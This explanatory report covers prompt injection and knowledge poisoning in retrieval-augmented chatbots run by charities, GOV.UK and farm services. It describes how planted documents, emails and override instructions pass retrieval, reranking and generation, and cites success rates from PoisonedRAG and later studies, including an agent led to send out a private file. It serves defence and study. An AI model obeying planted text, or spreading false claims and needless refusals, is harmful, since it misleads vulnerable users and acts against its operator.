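# Prompt injection in retrieval-augmented generation systems used by non-experts

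## What is a retrieval-augmented generation system, and who depends on it?

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is a way of answering questions with a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT. Software first finds documents relevant to the question, then gives them to the model to base its answer on. The documents the software can search are called its corpus. Government departments, farm advisory services and charities use RAG to build chatbots that answer questions from their existing material, such as guidance, manuals and policies. Users get a short answer in plain words, often with links to the source documents.

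The same design creates a security problem. The answer depends on what the corpus contains when a user asks a question, so a person who can add or alter a document in it may be able to change the answers everyone else gets.

### One question, from start to finish

A housing charity might run an assistant on its website that gives benefits advice to tenants and to the volunteers who answer the charity's phones. The assistant searches four sources: official government guidance, PDFs that staff upload, public web pages, and emails sent to the charity's advice inbox. A tenant might ask it whether her help with the rent will go down if her adult son moves back in.

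Much of the work happens before the user types anything. *Security and Privacy in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Palanisamy, Chalapathi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, divides the process into an offline phase, indexing, and an online phase that begins with the question. During indexing, the software cuts each document into passages, which it stores and retrieves as units. An embedding model turns each passage into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The index stores each vector with the original text and a note of its origin. Passages tend to be short. In *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, the paper that introduced RAG, Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) cut Wikipedia into 21 million chunks of 100 words each.

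Indexing can run without anyone watching. The Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) describes GOV.UK Chat, the British government's assistant, as a conversational RAG system. According to an engineering record, *Suitability of using Search API V2 for retrieval* (2025), the assistant's software picked up each page from a queue after publication and split it into chunks. The charity has a cruder arrangement, in which a nightly job indexes whatever has turned up in the upload folder, on the chosen websites and in the inbox.

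When the tenant's question arrives, the software turns it into a vector too, and the retriever looks for the passages whose vectors match it best. In Lewis and colleagues' system, the score is a dot product, which multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds up the results. The retriever keeps the passages with the highest scores, and during training it kept five or ten. The score measures how closely a passage matches the question, not whether the passage is true or who wrote it.

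Many systems then pass the candidates to a reranker, a slower model that reads the question and each passage together and improves their order. Reranking is optional, and Lewis and colleagues set records on question-answering tests without it. Suppose the charity's reranker leaves five passages at the top: two from official guidance on other adults in the household, one from a staff PDF, one from a local news site, and one from an email another advice agency sent in last month.

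The software then combines the charity's standing instructions, the five passages and the tenant's question into one piece of text, called the prompt. The language model, or generator, reads the prompt and writes an answer with links to the passages it used. The model receives the instructions and the passages as the same kind of text, with no dependable boundary between them.

Some users never see any of these parts. *Building AI-based advisory services for smallholder farmers* (Collis, Kinyua and colleagues, 2026) describes five farming assistants in Kenya and the Indian state of Bihar, and follows a call from a bean farmer in Embu County who asks in Swahili when to plant. One model transcribes her speech and another translates it into English. The system determines that the question needs a weather forecast and fetches one. The language model then finds planting calendars for beans in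 the corpus and writes a reply, which two more steps turn into spoken Swahili. She hears the reply over the phone five to eight seconds later, with no link to tap.

### Why builders adopted retrieval

A language model without retrieval answers from its parameters, the numbers set during training. Its knowledge stops at some date, and it sometimes invents things. In *A Systematic Literature Review of Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Brown, Roman and Devereux (2025) examined 128 highly cited studies and named "hallucinated facts" and "stale world knowledge" among the shortcomings that RAG addresses.

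Lewis and colleagues had tested both points. To test freshness, they listed 82 world leadership posts that changed hands between December 2016 and December 2018, built an index from Wikipedia as it stood on each date, and asked the same model who held each post. It named 70% of the 2016 leaders correctly with the 2016 index and 68% of the 2018 leaders with the 2018 index. When the index and year did not match, accuracy fell to 12% and 4%. To test invention, they showed human judges 452 pairs of short texts, one from RAG and one from the same kind of generator without retrieval. The judges found the RAG text more factual in 42.7% of pairs and the other text more factual in 7.1%.

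That generator had about 400 million parameters and is much weaker than current models, so the percentages are out of date. The leaders experiment still matters because the researchers changed the system's answers by replacing its documents, without changing the model. They list this as an advantage and describe the system's memory as "human-readable" and "human-writable". It allows a charity, for example, to correct its assistant on the day a benefit rate changes. But an outsider who gets a document into the index can also change the answers this way.

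Retrieval does not stop the model from using what it learned in training. On one benchmark, the 2020 system answered 11.8% of questions correctly even when no retrieved document contained the answer. GOV.UK Chat asks its model to ignore its earlier training data, according to the service's official record from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), but it cannot force the model to comply. Collis and colleagues recommend RAG for farm advice but warn that it is "not a full safety mechanism", since the retriever can fetch the wrong passage and the generator can still make things up. Builders therefore measure grounding, also called faithfulness, which is how far the retrieved passages support the answer, whether or not those passages are true.

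### Who can write to the charity's corpus

Each of the charity's four sources has its own set of possible authors.

| Source | Who can write to it | What stands in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Official guidance | Civil servants with publishing rights | The department's own review |
| Staff PDFs | Anyone with an upload login; the text often comes from a landlord, a council or another charity | A glance from whoever uploads the file |
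| Public web pages | The site's owner and, where a page takes comments or open edits, any visitor | The charity's choice of sites, made once at set-up |
| Incoming emails | Anyone who knows the address | A spam filter |

An attacker can use the last two rows without breaking into anything. NVIDIA's *Mitigating Stored Prompt Injection Attacks Against LLM Applications* explains that an attacker can type harmful text into a public web form, or leave it on wikis and code repositories that other people's software is likely to collect. It advises developers to consider the risk of letting "anyone who has ever had write access" to a source communicate directly with the model, and possibly with its users.

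GOV.UK Chat uses a much narrower range of sources. DSIT says it answers only from GOV.UK content, roughly the first row of the table. The charity could apply the same restriction, but national guidance covers little of what its tenants ask about, such as local hardship funds, a particular landlord's repairs policy or a letter they have just received. Farm services also need more sources. Most of the teams that Collis and colleagues studied used dozens to more than 100, often manuals from research institutes and government agencies, and found that checking them was still slow manual work.

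### Prompt injection, knowledge poisoning and the harm they do

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow instructions its operator did not intend. The *prompt injection* entry in the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) attributes the weakness to "the concatenation of untrusted input with a prompt" written by a more trusted party. In a direct injection, the user types the text, according to the summary of NIST's categories in IBM's *How AI can be hacked with prompt injection*. In an indirect injection, the text arrives inside retrieved content, and the user has only asked a question.

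NVIDIA observes that a user who tricks a chatbot generally affects only the answer they receive, while text in a shared document store can affect every user whose question retrieves it. Published test results often concern the first case. The Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports that pilot users made 508 attempts to "jailbreak" the assistant, that is, to trick it into an inappropriate or harmful response, and that its safeguards stopped every one. This is good evidence about attacks typed into the question box, but it doesn't cover text that arrives through the charity's inbox.

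In knowledge poisoning, an attacker places false statements in the corpus and the system repeats them. The text doesn't need to contain an instruction. NVIDIA gives the example of an assistant that looks up medicines. Someone inserts text that exaggerates side effects or recommends a dangerous dose, the retriever finds it, and the model passes it on as information. For the charity, the false text could be a web page giving the wrong deadline for challenging a benefits decision.

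Sources use these terms differently. NVIDIA treats the false medical text as part of stored prompt injection, and MeriTalk, a US government-technology news outlet, describes NIST's indirect attacks simply as manipulation of the outside data that influences a model. The terms are worth keeping separate because a false deadline contains no command and reads like any other sentence in a leaflet. A "planted document" is any document that someone has added or altered to manipulate a RAG system, whether by instruction or by false statement.

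As for what attackers want, Cisco, whose staff helped write the 2025 edition of NIST's taxonomy of attacks, recalls that the previous edition sorted attacks on predictive AI under three objectives: breaking availability, violating integrity and compromising privacy. They carry over easily to the charity:

- A privacy attack leaks data. The assistant might reveal what a tenant typed earlier in the conversation, or details from somebody else's email in the corpus.
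- An integrity attack produces wrong answers, such as a false eligibility rule or a fraudster's phone number in place of the helpline.
- An availability attack produces refusals. The assistant declines to discuss eviction, and the tenant concludes that no help exists.

Refusals may be the easiest of these to overlook, since an assistant that turns a question down looks cautious rather than broken.

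### Who asks, who runs it and who supplies it

Each of these answers involves a user, an operator and at least one supplier. The user asks the question, and a non-expert user relies on the answer without training in security or in the subject. The operator is the organisation that deploys the assistant and decides what goes into the corpus. The supplier provides the model or the platform. For GOV.UK Chat, the operator is the Government Digital Service, and the suppliers are Amazon, whose Bedrock platform hosts the model, and Anthropic, whose Claude models write the answers. A supplier can make its model more resistant to prompt injection, but it does not control what an operator indexes, such as the emails a charity adds to its corpus.

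GOV.UK Chat has grown quickly from a small base. In two pilots, more than 10,000 people asked it about 26,000 questions, and the team's accuracy score rose from 76% to 90%. The remaining 10% includes many answers that dealt with only part of a question, so some answers normally fall short even when no attacker is involved. According to the Government Digital Service's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026), another 7,800 people asked 15,000 questions between a quiet release on 26 March 2026 and the official launch on 14 May. Demand was strongest on tax, driving and transport, and benefits. The app had 563,000 registered users in May, all of whom could opt in to the chatbot, according to *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app* (Trendall, 2026).

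Farming assistants are far larger. MahaVISTAAR, a chatbot launched under the Indian state of Maharashtra's AI policy for agriculture, searches material from research institutes and the national agriculture department. Farmers downloaded it more than 3 million times within months, according to the World Bank's *Small AI Transforms Farming in India* (2026). It shows where each answer comes from "so farmers know they can trust it", but a link to the source of a passage doesn't show whether the passage is right. FarmerChat, from the non-profit Digital Green, had over 1 million users across India, Kenya, Ethiopia, Nigeria and Brazil by February 2026, according to its *Cultivating the Future* (2026). Rural Voice's *Digital Green's AI Farming Assistant Crosses 10 Lakh Users* gives a million for India alone, counting extension workers as well as farmers. These figures come from the operators and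 funders themselves, and downloads are a weaker measure of use than questions asked.

In a 2025 study that Digital Green cites, 70% of farmers had applied FarmerChat's recommendations within 30 days, and 73% of users had never used a digital advisory service before. Collis and colleagues report that a third of the more than 800 farmers in a survey found the information hard to understand, even though the group was better educated than the average smallholder. Interviews suggested that farmers often pass the advice on to their peers, so a bad answer may reach more people than the one who asked.

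Some people depend on these systems through an intermediary. In Malawi, where around 30% of people do not read or write, according to NVIDIA, the aid organisation Opportunity International runs Ulangizi, a WhatsApp chatbot that draws on the government's farming manual. Devex describes a farmer who had a sick goat but no smartphone. A local support agent photographed the animal, sent the pictures to the chatbot and read its advice aloud to her. Neither woman was well placed to check the advice against the manual.

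Operators vary as much as users do. GOV.UK Chat has its own data scientists and engineers, and the UK's AI Security Institute helped with its safety checks before launch. Collis and colleagues report that Opportunity International sped up its work in Malawi and then Kenya by partnering with Gooey.ai, a low-code platform, on which people assemble software mostly from ready-made parts. Kravitz's *Building More Builders* presents low-code platforms, and no-code platforms that require no programming, as a way for non-technical staff to create and deploy AI tools themselves.

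The charity is at this end of the range. Its office manager built the assistant on a no-code platform, connected the inbox because tenants kept asking about letters, and has never had a reason to think that an email could change an answer. In the Kenyan service, Gooey.ai hosts the retrieval tools, the WhatsApp connection and the logs. To find out why someone received a particular answer, an operator with a similar arrangement has to start by looking in another company's system.

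## Why does a language model obey text it was only meant to read?

A language model has learned to follow instructions, but its prompt doesn't reliably separate the operator's text from the retrieved passages. An instruction inside a retrieved email therefore looks much like one from the operator.

### One sequence of tokens

Before the model processes a prompt, software splits it into one sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model predicts the next token from all the tokens so far, adds it to the end and repeats. In the housing charity's assistant, the model bases each prediction on the standing instructions, the tenant's question about her son and last month's email from another advice agency. It initially represents the word "must" with the same list of numbers whether the charity or a stranger wrote it.

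Early models continued whatever text they received. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) recounts that a model given a sum might respond with another sum. People got answers by laying the prompt out as a dialogue, and developers later turned that layout into role labels, which mark text as coming from the operator, the user or an outside tool such as a web search. Training teaches the model to follow the user's text and to treat a tool's text as information. This distinction is therefore a learned habit that no separate part of the software enforces.

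Ye and colleagues tested how well the habit holds using probes, small classifiers that estimate from a model's internal state which role the model has assigned to a piece of text. They trained the probes on identical text under different labels, so that the probes could learn only the effect of the label. Then they relabelled the users' messages in 200 real conversations as tool output. If the models assigned roles by label, the score for "user" should have dropped to about zero. Across four models it stayed between 76% and 88%, which means the models assigned roles mainly by how the text sounded.

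This misreading also predicted whether attacks succeeded. In 1,000 attempts to make an AI agent send out a private file, the success rate was 2% when the planted command registered least strongly as the user's words and 70% when it registered most strongly. The four models probed had 20 to 120 billion parameters, and the figures may differ for larger ones. The result fits the judgement in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) that labels, dividers and written warnings are useful practice but "do not create a hard security boundary".

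### The comparison with SQL injection

The security company Preamble reported the weakness privately to OpenAI on 3 May 2022, according to its *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3*. Riley Goodside later showed publicly that GPT-3, when asked to translate a sentence, would follow an instruction contained in it. That September, Willison (2022) proposed the name "prompt injection" in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, after SQL injection, an attack on databases that dates from the 1990s.

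SQL is the language software uses to send requests to a database. Suppose the charity's volunteers look up tenants by typing a surname into a box. Carelessly written software pastes whatever they type into the middle of an SQL command. If someone types a fragment of SQL instead of a surname, the database runs it as part of the command, because nothing marks where the programmer's command was supposed to end. In Willison's example, a false username deletes the table of users.

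A parameterised query prevents this attack. The programmer sends the command with a gap in it, such as `SELECT * FROM tenants WHERE surname = ?`, and sends the surname separately. According to PostgreSQL's *PREPARE*, a page of documentation for a widely used database, the database parses and analyses the command first and substitutes the values only when it executes the command. The structure of the command is therefore fixed before the surname is added. If a stranger types a deletion command into the surname box, the database searches for a tenant with that text as a surname and does not run it. OWASP's *Query Parameterization*, from a foundation that publishes software security guidance, says the method lets a database tell code from data "regardless of what user input is supplied".

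Willison wanted the same thing for language models, with one parameter for the instructions and another for the data. A reader pointed out that one version of GPT-3 already accepted them separately, and that text in the data field could still override the instructions. Separate fields make little difference if the model processes the contents of both in the same way. Four days after naming the problem, Willison wrote in *I don't know how to solve prompt injection* (2022) that he knew how to beat SQL injection but had "no idea how to reliably beat prompt injection". By April 2023 he thought separate parameters would be "extremely difficult, if not impossible" to implement with the current design of language models.

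### Retrieval lets an outsider give the orders

In those first examples, the attacker was the person typing. Greshake, Endres and colleagues moved the attack into retrieved content in *Not what you've signed up for* (2023) and named it indirect prompt injection. They demonstrated it on Microsoft's Bing Chat, code-completion tools and their own test applications built around GPT-4. They argued that once a model works from retrieved text, processing an untrusted document is like running a stranger's program. The systems they tested are now old, but this description of the problem still applies to RAG.

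They distinguished attacks placed where a search may retrieve them, on a website or in a set of documents, from attacks that somebody sends, for example by email. The charity's corpus is open to both. They also noticed that an attacker may only need to give the model a goal. The model might then find its own way to pursue it, such as leaving things out of a summary or searching for sources that support a false claim. They expected people to believe the result, because the model sounds confident and users take it to be impartial. They wrote that this risk rises when the answer is hard to check, as when the source is a long document or in another language.

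### The confused deputy

In December 2025 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre published *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which warns against taking the SQL comparison too far. David C, the centre's technical director for platforms research, argues that engineers can enforce the difference between commands and data in a database because it already handles them differently, whereas a language model has no such difference to enforce because "there is only ever 'next token'". He worries that the comparison encourages experienced web developers to expect an equivalent of the parameterised query, and he proposes treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy".

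The idea of a confused deputy comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy*, which tells a "nearly true story" about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. UT Austin's lecture slides, also titled *The Confused Deputy*, set out the steps. Tymshare's compiler, a program that translates users' code, had permission to write to the billing file because it recorded how much computing each user consumed. Users didn't have that permission, but they could tell the compiler where to save its debugging notes, and one of them gave the name of the billing file. The operating system checked that the compiler was allowed to write there and let it overwrite the bills.

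The compiler was acting for both the company and the user, and it used the company's authority to carry out the user's request. *The Confused Deputy* traces the problem to separating a resource's name from the permission to use it. Engineers can join the two with a "capability", a token that both identifies a file and grants the right to write to it. A user who has to supply a capability for the debugging file can't supply one for the billing file instead, because she doesn't have one.

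A language model is a deputy in the same sense, but there is no file name or permission check at the point where the confusion happens. David C therefore thinks operators can only make a successful injection less likely and less damaging, and that some systems cannot tolerate the remaining risk and should not use a language model. Much of his advice concerns models that can use tools to send messages or change records, which the charity's assistant does not do. The assistant's borrowed authority is to answer in the charity's name and to read everything in the corpus, and the sender of an email has no right to do either.

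### Will anyone ever fix it completely?

David C infers from the way models work that there is no built-in boundary to rely on. He then predicts, hedging with "very possible" and "a good chance", that nobody will ever mitigate prompt injection as thoroughly as SQL injection. Even SQL injection still appears in new software, because developers don't always apply the known fix.

OpenAI and Google make similar forecasts. In *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), about its AI web browser, OpenAI says that prompt injection, much like scams aimed at people, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", and that the nature of the problem makes firm guarantees difficult. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, says it is "not the kind of technical problem you 'solve' and move on". Neither company offers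 a proof, but both have extensive experience of attacking their own products and little to gain by telling customers that the products will stay vulnerable. The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved* objects that the comparison with scams moves responsibility onto users, because people can learn to recognise a scam but only the supplier can repair the model.

Several papers from 2026 do offer theorems. Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, start from a minimum requirement. If two versions of an untrusted text mean the same thing, the model should make the same decisions about refusing, using tools and writing to memory. They then ask how well any test could tell, from the model's internal representations, whether a piece of text came from a trusted source. With trusted and untrusted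 text equally common, the lowest possible error rate is

P = ½ (1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, is 1 if the two sets of representations never overlap and 0 if they have identical distributions. At a TV of 0.9, even the best test is wrong 5% of the time. The model also has to take untrusted text into account, since otherwise it couldn't answer questions about it. And there are endless ways to reword a text, while training covers a finite number. They conclude that no mechanism working only inside this shared process can guarantee perfect protection.

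The result is narrower than the paper's claim of impossibility. Training on some wordings doesn't guarantee good behaviour on the rest, but that doesn't mean the model will misbehave on them, and the proof draws that conclusion without showing a failure. Pant and colleagues assume the overlap deep inside the model and support the assumption with measurements on one small model. When they tried five known attack techniques on two small models, neither model complied. The theorem also doesn't cover systems that keep instructions and data apart by design, or that leave decisions to software outside the model.

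*The Defense Trilemma* (2026) has similar limits. It concerns wrappers, programs that rewrite a prompt before the model receives it. If a wrapper leaves every safe prompt unchanged and treats similar prompts similarly, it must also leave unchanged some prompt exactly on the border of safety. Under further conditions, it must also let some unsafe prompts through. The proof doesn't cover systems that can reject a prompt instead of rewriting it.

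### Building the separation

Other researchers have tried to build the missing boundary into the model. *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) gives every token two possible vectors, one for instructions and one for data. The data vector is the ordinary vector rotated by 90 degrees, which is done by taking its numbers in pairs and turning each pair (x, y) into (−y, x). The surrounding software chooses between the two vectors based on where the text came from, so an attacker cannot change the choice by what they write in a document.

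The researchers fine-tuned six models of 7 to 13 billion parameters on ordinary tasks, with no examples of attacks. Compared with models that relied on written labels, the average attack success rate fell from 14.7% to 4.9% on one set of indirect injections and from 45% to 36% on another. When planted instructions were given the vectors meant for real ones, the model followed them almost twice as often, which is good evidence that the rotation caused the improvement. A simple classifier could tell instructions from data with perfect accuracy at the rotated model's first layer, yet some attacks still succeeded, so a model can follow orders in text even when its internal representation clearly marks that text as data. The tests covered only single exchanges, not conversations.

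Work of this kind continues, for instance with learned controls on the model's attention in *Heads of Security* (2026), but operators mostly cannot use it themselves. *Prompt Control-Flow Integrity* (2026) makes this point about StruQ, an earlier design that puts instructions and data in separate channels and needs a specially trained model. The charity's office manager uses whatever model the no-code platform supplies.

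Another approach assumes that the model may follow injected instructions and uses the software around it to limit the harm. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) proves that injections are harmless if, from the moment the model first reads untrusted text, a monitor blocks every tool they could call. The proof covers only injections that make a single call, and it needs extra assumptions for a system that must restore the tools to serve the next request. It offers the charity little, because the harm there lies in the words of the answer, and blocking tools doesn't stop the assistant from giving a tenant the wrong phone number.

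Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, think that separating instructions from data is too narrow a goal. This is a change of emphasis for Abdelnabi, who also worked on Greshake and colleagues' paper. Their example is an email that requests a travel refund and states that the head of department has approved it. Labelling that statement as data doesn't establish whether the approval is real, which is what matters. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) similarly predicts that separation, "if attainable", would stop many attacks but not those that work through false information.

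Their proof compares two situations that look identical to the system. Suppose an email tells the charity that the council has extended the deadline for its hardship fund, which is true in one case and an attacker's invention in the other. If the assistant has the same evidence in both cases, it must repeat the claim with the same probability, p. It then spreads the false claim with probability p and withholds the true one with probability 1 − p, so reducing one error increases the other. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian acknowledge that the theorem doesn't prove that such pairs always exist, because that depends on what the system can verify. The charity could check a claim about a national benefit against official guidance, but the email may be its only source for a landlord's new repairs number.

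## How does a planted document come to change an answer?

A planted document changes an answer only if it enters the corpus, the retriever selects it for the question, the reranker (if there is one) keeps it near the top, and the generator acts on it.

Suppose a stranger emails the housing charity's inbox with a false closing date for the council's hardship fund, and the nightly job indexes the email. The chance that a tenant who asks about the fund receives the false date is then

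P(false answer) = P(retrieved) × P(kept by the reranker, if retrieved) × P(repeated by the generator, if kept)

For example, chances of 80%, 50% and 70% multiply to an overall chance of 28%. Published success rates range from 1% or less to 100%, partly because researchers included different stages and gave the planted document different amounts of competition.

A planted passage can make the generator fail in three ways. The generator can follow an instruction in the passage, which is the weakness behind prompt injection. It can repeat a false statement from the passage, and in doing so it follows the operator's instruction to answer from the documents. Or it can refuse to answer, because the passage orders a refusal or makes the available information seem insufficient or an answer seem unsafe.

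### Getting into the corpus

Experiments usually assume that the first stage, getting a document into the database, succeeds. In *PoisonedRAG*, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) added their texts to the database themselves. They reasoned that an attacker could edit Wikipedia, publish a web page or, as an insider, add text to a company's private documents, and cited an estimate that a malicious editor could alter 6.5% of Wikipedia's documents. In *Machine Against the RAG*, Shafran, Schuster and Shmatikov (2024) assumed an attacker who could add one document and keep editing it but could not change anyone else's, as on a review site or a forum.

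Both teams tested some automatic filters separately, but their main success rates apply only once the planted document is among those the system searches. Getting it there is easy at the charity, where an email only has to pass a spam filter to reach the inbox, but hard at GOV.UK Chat, where an attacker would need a way to publish on GOV.UK.

### Five texts among millions

Zou and colleagues identified two conditions and found that a planted text must meet both to change an answer. The retrieval condition is that the retriever returns the text among its passages for the target question. The generation condition is that the model gives the attacker's chosen answer when it reads that text alone. The researchers also tested an older attack whose texts the retriever returned almost every time, but the model gave the chosen answer for only 1% of questions because the texts contained nothing that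 would lead to it.

Their attacker picks a question and a wrong answer in advance and can add five texts to the corpus for each question, but cannot read the rest of the corpus. The attacker also cannot see or query the language model. In the harder "black-box" version, the attacker knows nothing about the retriever either. In the "white-box" version, the attacker has the retriever's parameters, which is realistic when an operator uses a publicly available one. Both versions assume the attacker knows how the user will word the question.

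The tests used three public collections of questions, each with its own corpus:

- Natural Questions, which consists of real Google searches, with 2.7 million texts from Wikipedia.
- HotpotQA, whose questions need facts from more than one text, with 5.2 million texts from Wikipedia.
- MS-MARCO, which consists of real Bing searches, with 8.8 million texts from web pages.

The researchers took 100 questions with short factual answers from each collection, and GPT-4 supplied a wrong answer to each. The system retrieved five passages and had no reranker. The black-box attack succeeded on 88% to 99% of questions across eight language models. An attack counted as successful if the wrong answer appeared anywhere in the output, so the count could include outputs that mentioned the wrong answer only to reject it. When the researchers checked the Natural Questions results by hand for five of the models,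 they got similar rates, from 86% to 98%.

The size of the corpus gave almost no protection. The black-box attack succeeded on 94% to 100% of the questions on a Wikipedia corpus of 21 million passages. The retriever returns only the best matches for a question, so unrelated passages don't displace the planted ones, however many there are. The attack's success depends on how many good matches the corpus holds for that question.

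The share of retrieved passages that are planted also matters. The attacker added five texts and the system retrieved five, so planted texts made up 96% of the retrieved passages on Natural Questions, 89% on MS-MARCO and all of them on HotpotQA. When the researchers retrieved 50 passages instead, the black-box version's success rate on HotpotQA fell sharply but was still 41%, even though at most five of the passages were planted.

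Real users don't word their questions as the attacker expects. When the researchers had GPT-4 rephrase each question, the black-box attack's success rate fell from 97% to 87% on Natural Questions, from 99% to 93% on HotpotQA and from 91% to 79% on MS-MARCO. Tenants ask about the hardship fund in different ways, so an attack on those questions would also succeed a little less often.

In the black-box version of the attack, the system retrieved a planted text for only three of 1,000 questions that the attacker had not targeted, and none of the answers changed. If the charity's office manager tried a few dozen ordinary questions after such an attack, she would probably find nothing wrong.

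### Adding a reranker or more correct documents

Two later studies re-ran PoisonedRAG's attack under conditions less favourable to the attacker. In *Reranker Helps, but Not Enough*, Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026) added a reranker they had trained only on clean documents from the same field. They also adjusted the candidates to remove one of the planted texts' advantages before scoring. On Natural Questions, with a model of 8 billion parameters, the black-box attack's success rate fell from 72.6% to 34.8% with one reranker and to 31.6% with another.

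Planted instructions did much worse, with their success rate falling from 67.2% to 2.4% and 4.6%. Rerankers process the question and the passage together, which Yang and colleagues think lets them detect when parts of the passage don't fit with each other. A false statement written as ordinary prose has less of this incoherence. However, the same researchers also showed that other planted texts can survive reranking.

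In *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025) repeated the black-box attack without a reranker, using GPT-4o-mini as the generator. Its success rate on Natural Questions was 62%, compared with the 97% that Zou and colleagues had reported with an older model. Adding five correct texts to the corpus for each targeted question lowered the rate to 11%, and adding 30 lowered it to 3%. In the original corpus, the retriever found only one correct text for most questions, which left the other places in its results open for planted texts.

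This is a favourable case for the defender, because Zhang and colleagues wrote the extra texts so that the retriever would find them. An attack designed to give each planted text more influence still succeeded on 50% of questions with five extra texts and 20% with 30. Even so, the experiment suggests that the charity's answers are most exposed when few other texts support them. Several pages of official guidance may explain how an adult son affects help with the rent, but the closing date of a local hardship fund may appear on one council page, or only in an email.

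The benchmark also shows that the success of each kind of planted text depends on the generator. In Zou and colleagues' test on Natural Questions, planted instructions succeeded 62% of the time and planted false statements 97%. With GPT-4o-mini, instructions succeeded 94% of the time and false statements 62%. An operator therefore can't assume that a model that resists one kind of planted text will resist the other.

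### Making an attack pass every stage

A separate group of studies concerns generative engine optimisation, the practice of editing web content so that AI systems recommend it. Some of these studies use prompt injection to push a product up a model's list of recommendations, and the strongest attacks reportedly succeed about 80% of the time. Yin, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can It Reach the Generator?* that the earlier tests handed the altered document straight to the generator. But adding text to a document changes how well it matches a query, so the attack itself may make the document lose its place in the results.

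Yin and colleagues put the altered document back into the corpus, indexed it again and ran the whole system. They recorded three indicators:

- Retrieval survival: the retriever places the document among its top ten.
- Reranking exposure: the reranker places it among the top five, which are the only ones the generator reads.
- Generation success: the product's title appears among the three that the generator recommends.

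The corpus consisted of Amazon product descriptions. The researchers tested seven attacks with two retrievers, one matching words and the other matching meanings, and used 200 shopping queries for each. Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, was both the reranker and the generator. In the main test, the reranker placed the attacker's product tenth before the attack, so the generator would not have received it.

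One attack was a fixed instruction to override the model's task. In three others, a second language model refined the planted text. The other three were gradient-based, meaning they used the target model's internal numbers to choose the text. The table gives averages over the two retrievers, with a range where a row covers several attacks.

| Kind of attack | Retrieval survival | Reranking exposure | Generation success |
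|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed override instruction (one attack) | 59% | 21% | 15% |
| Refined by a language model (three attacks) | 88–95% | 43–68% | 40–54% |
| Gradient-based (three attacks) | 71–77% | 2–5% | 1–2% |

With the fixed instruction, the retriever kept 59% of the altered documents, the reranker passed on about 35% of those, and the generator recommended about 72% of what it received, so the system recommended 15% of the altered documents overall. When the researchers skipped retrieval and kept the reranker, the same attack succeeded about 44% of the time.

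The gradient-based attacks failed mainly at the reranker. Their success rate had already fallen to about 2% when the researchers skipped retrieval, so the retriever can't be the main reason. The success rates of the attacks refined by a language model fell much less, and one of these attacks did slightly better in the full system than in the test without retrieval.

Generation success is a lenient measure because the generator recommends three of five products, so a product in the final five would have a 60% chance of being recommended even if the generator chose at random. Much of the attackers' success therefore came from getting the product into the final five, and the figures are weaker evidence of whether the generator then obeyed a planted instruction.

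In a test with fixed search results, adding the reranker raised average attack success by 16.5%, and cutting its list to five lowered it by only 4.6%. This appears to contradict what Yang and colleagues found. A likely reason is that Yang and colleagues used small models trained only to score relevance, whereas the reranker in this test, Qwen3-8B, is a general language model that reads the candidates as part of a prompt, so a planted instruction can influence it as well as the generator. An operator whose platform advertises "reranking" would need to know which kind of reranker it uses.

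### Why the two sets of results differ

PoisonedRAG's 90% and the 15% for a fixed instruction measure different things. Yin and colleagues' criticism of earlier tests doesn't apply to PoisonedRAG, because Zou and colleagues made their texts compete for retrieval. But their basic set-up had no reranker, and Yang and colleagues' results suggest that adding one could have halved the attack's success rate.

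The amount of competition differed even more. Zou and colleagues added five new texts that agreed with one another and could fill every place in the context. Yin and colleagues altered one existing document, which had to displace genuine products that suited the query. The tasks also differed. A factual question has one right answer, and when all five passages give the same wrong answer, nothing else in the context contradicts it. A shopping query has many acceptable answers, and the attacker's product only needs to be one of three.

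The charity's assistant could resemble either experiment, depending on the question. If a tenant asks about something that only one email covers, a planted email could easily make up most of the relevant context, as in PoisonedRAG. If she asks about a national benefit, a planted document competes with official pages. The charity's system has a reranker, but the office manager didn't choose it and has no figures on how it ranks planted text.

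### How much of the context has to be false

*In RAG We Trust?* (Fasolino, 2026) examined only the last stage. The system retrieved three passages for each question, and software then altered none, one, two or all of them, for example by changing a place name or a number. The generator was a compressed version of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, small enough to run on a laptop with 8 GB of memory. The September 2026 version replaces an earlier one in which the baseline, meant to have no altered passages, contained one.

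| Passages altered, out of three | Correct answers lost | Answers containing the altered detail | Answers that declined to commit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4% | 0% | 31.3% |
| 1 | 35.7% | 10.8% | 34.8% |
| 2 | 54.0% | 23.5% | 46.0% |
| 3 | 72.0% | 15.2% | 62.9% |

The first column of results covers only questions that the model answered correctly before the change. When one passage in three was false, the model no longer answered more than a third of them correctly. It repeated the false detail much less often than it lost the right answer, and as more of the context became false, it increasingly said that it did not have enough information. In more than half of the answers that contained an altered detail, the model also declined to commit, so a cautious sentence at the end of an answer doesn't mean that the model has rejected the false information before it.

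The experiment used only 37 distinct questions, and the 95% confidence interval for the last row runs from 51.5% to 92%. The software could alter a passage only if it found a suitable word or number in it, so the rows contain different mixtures of questions. The figures clearly rise from row to row, but their exact values would not apply to another system.

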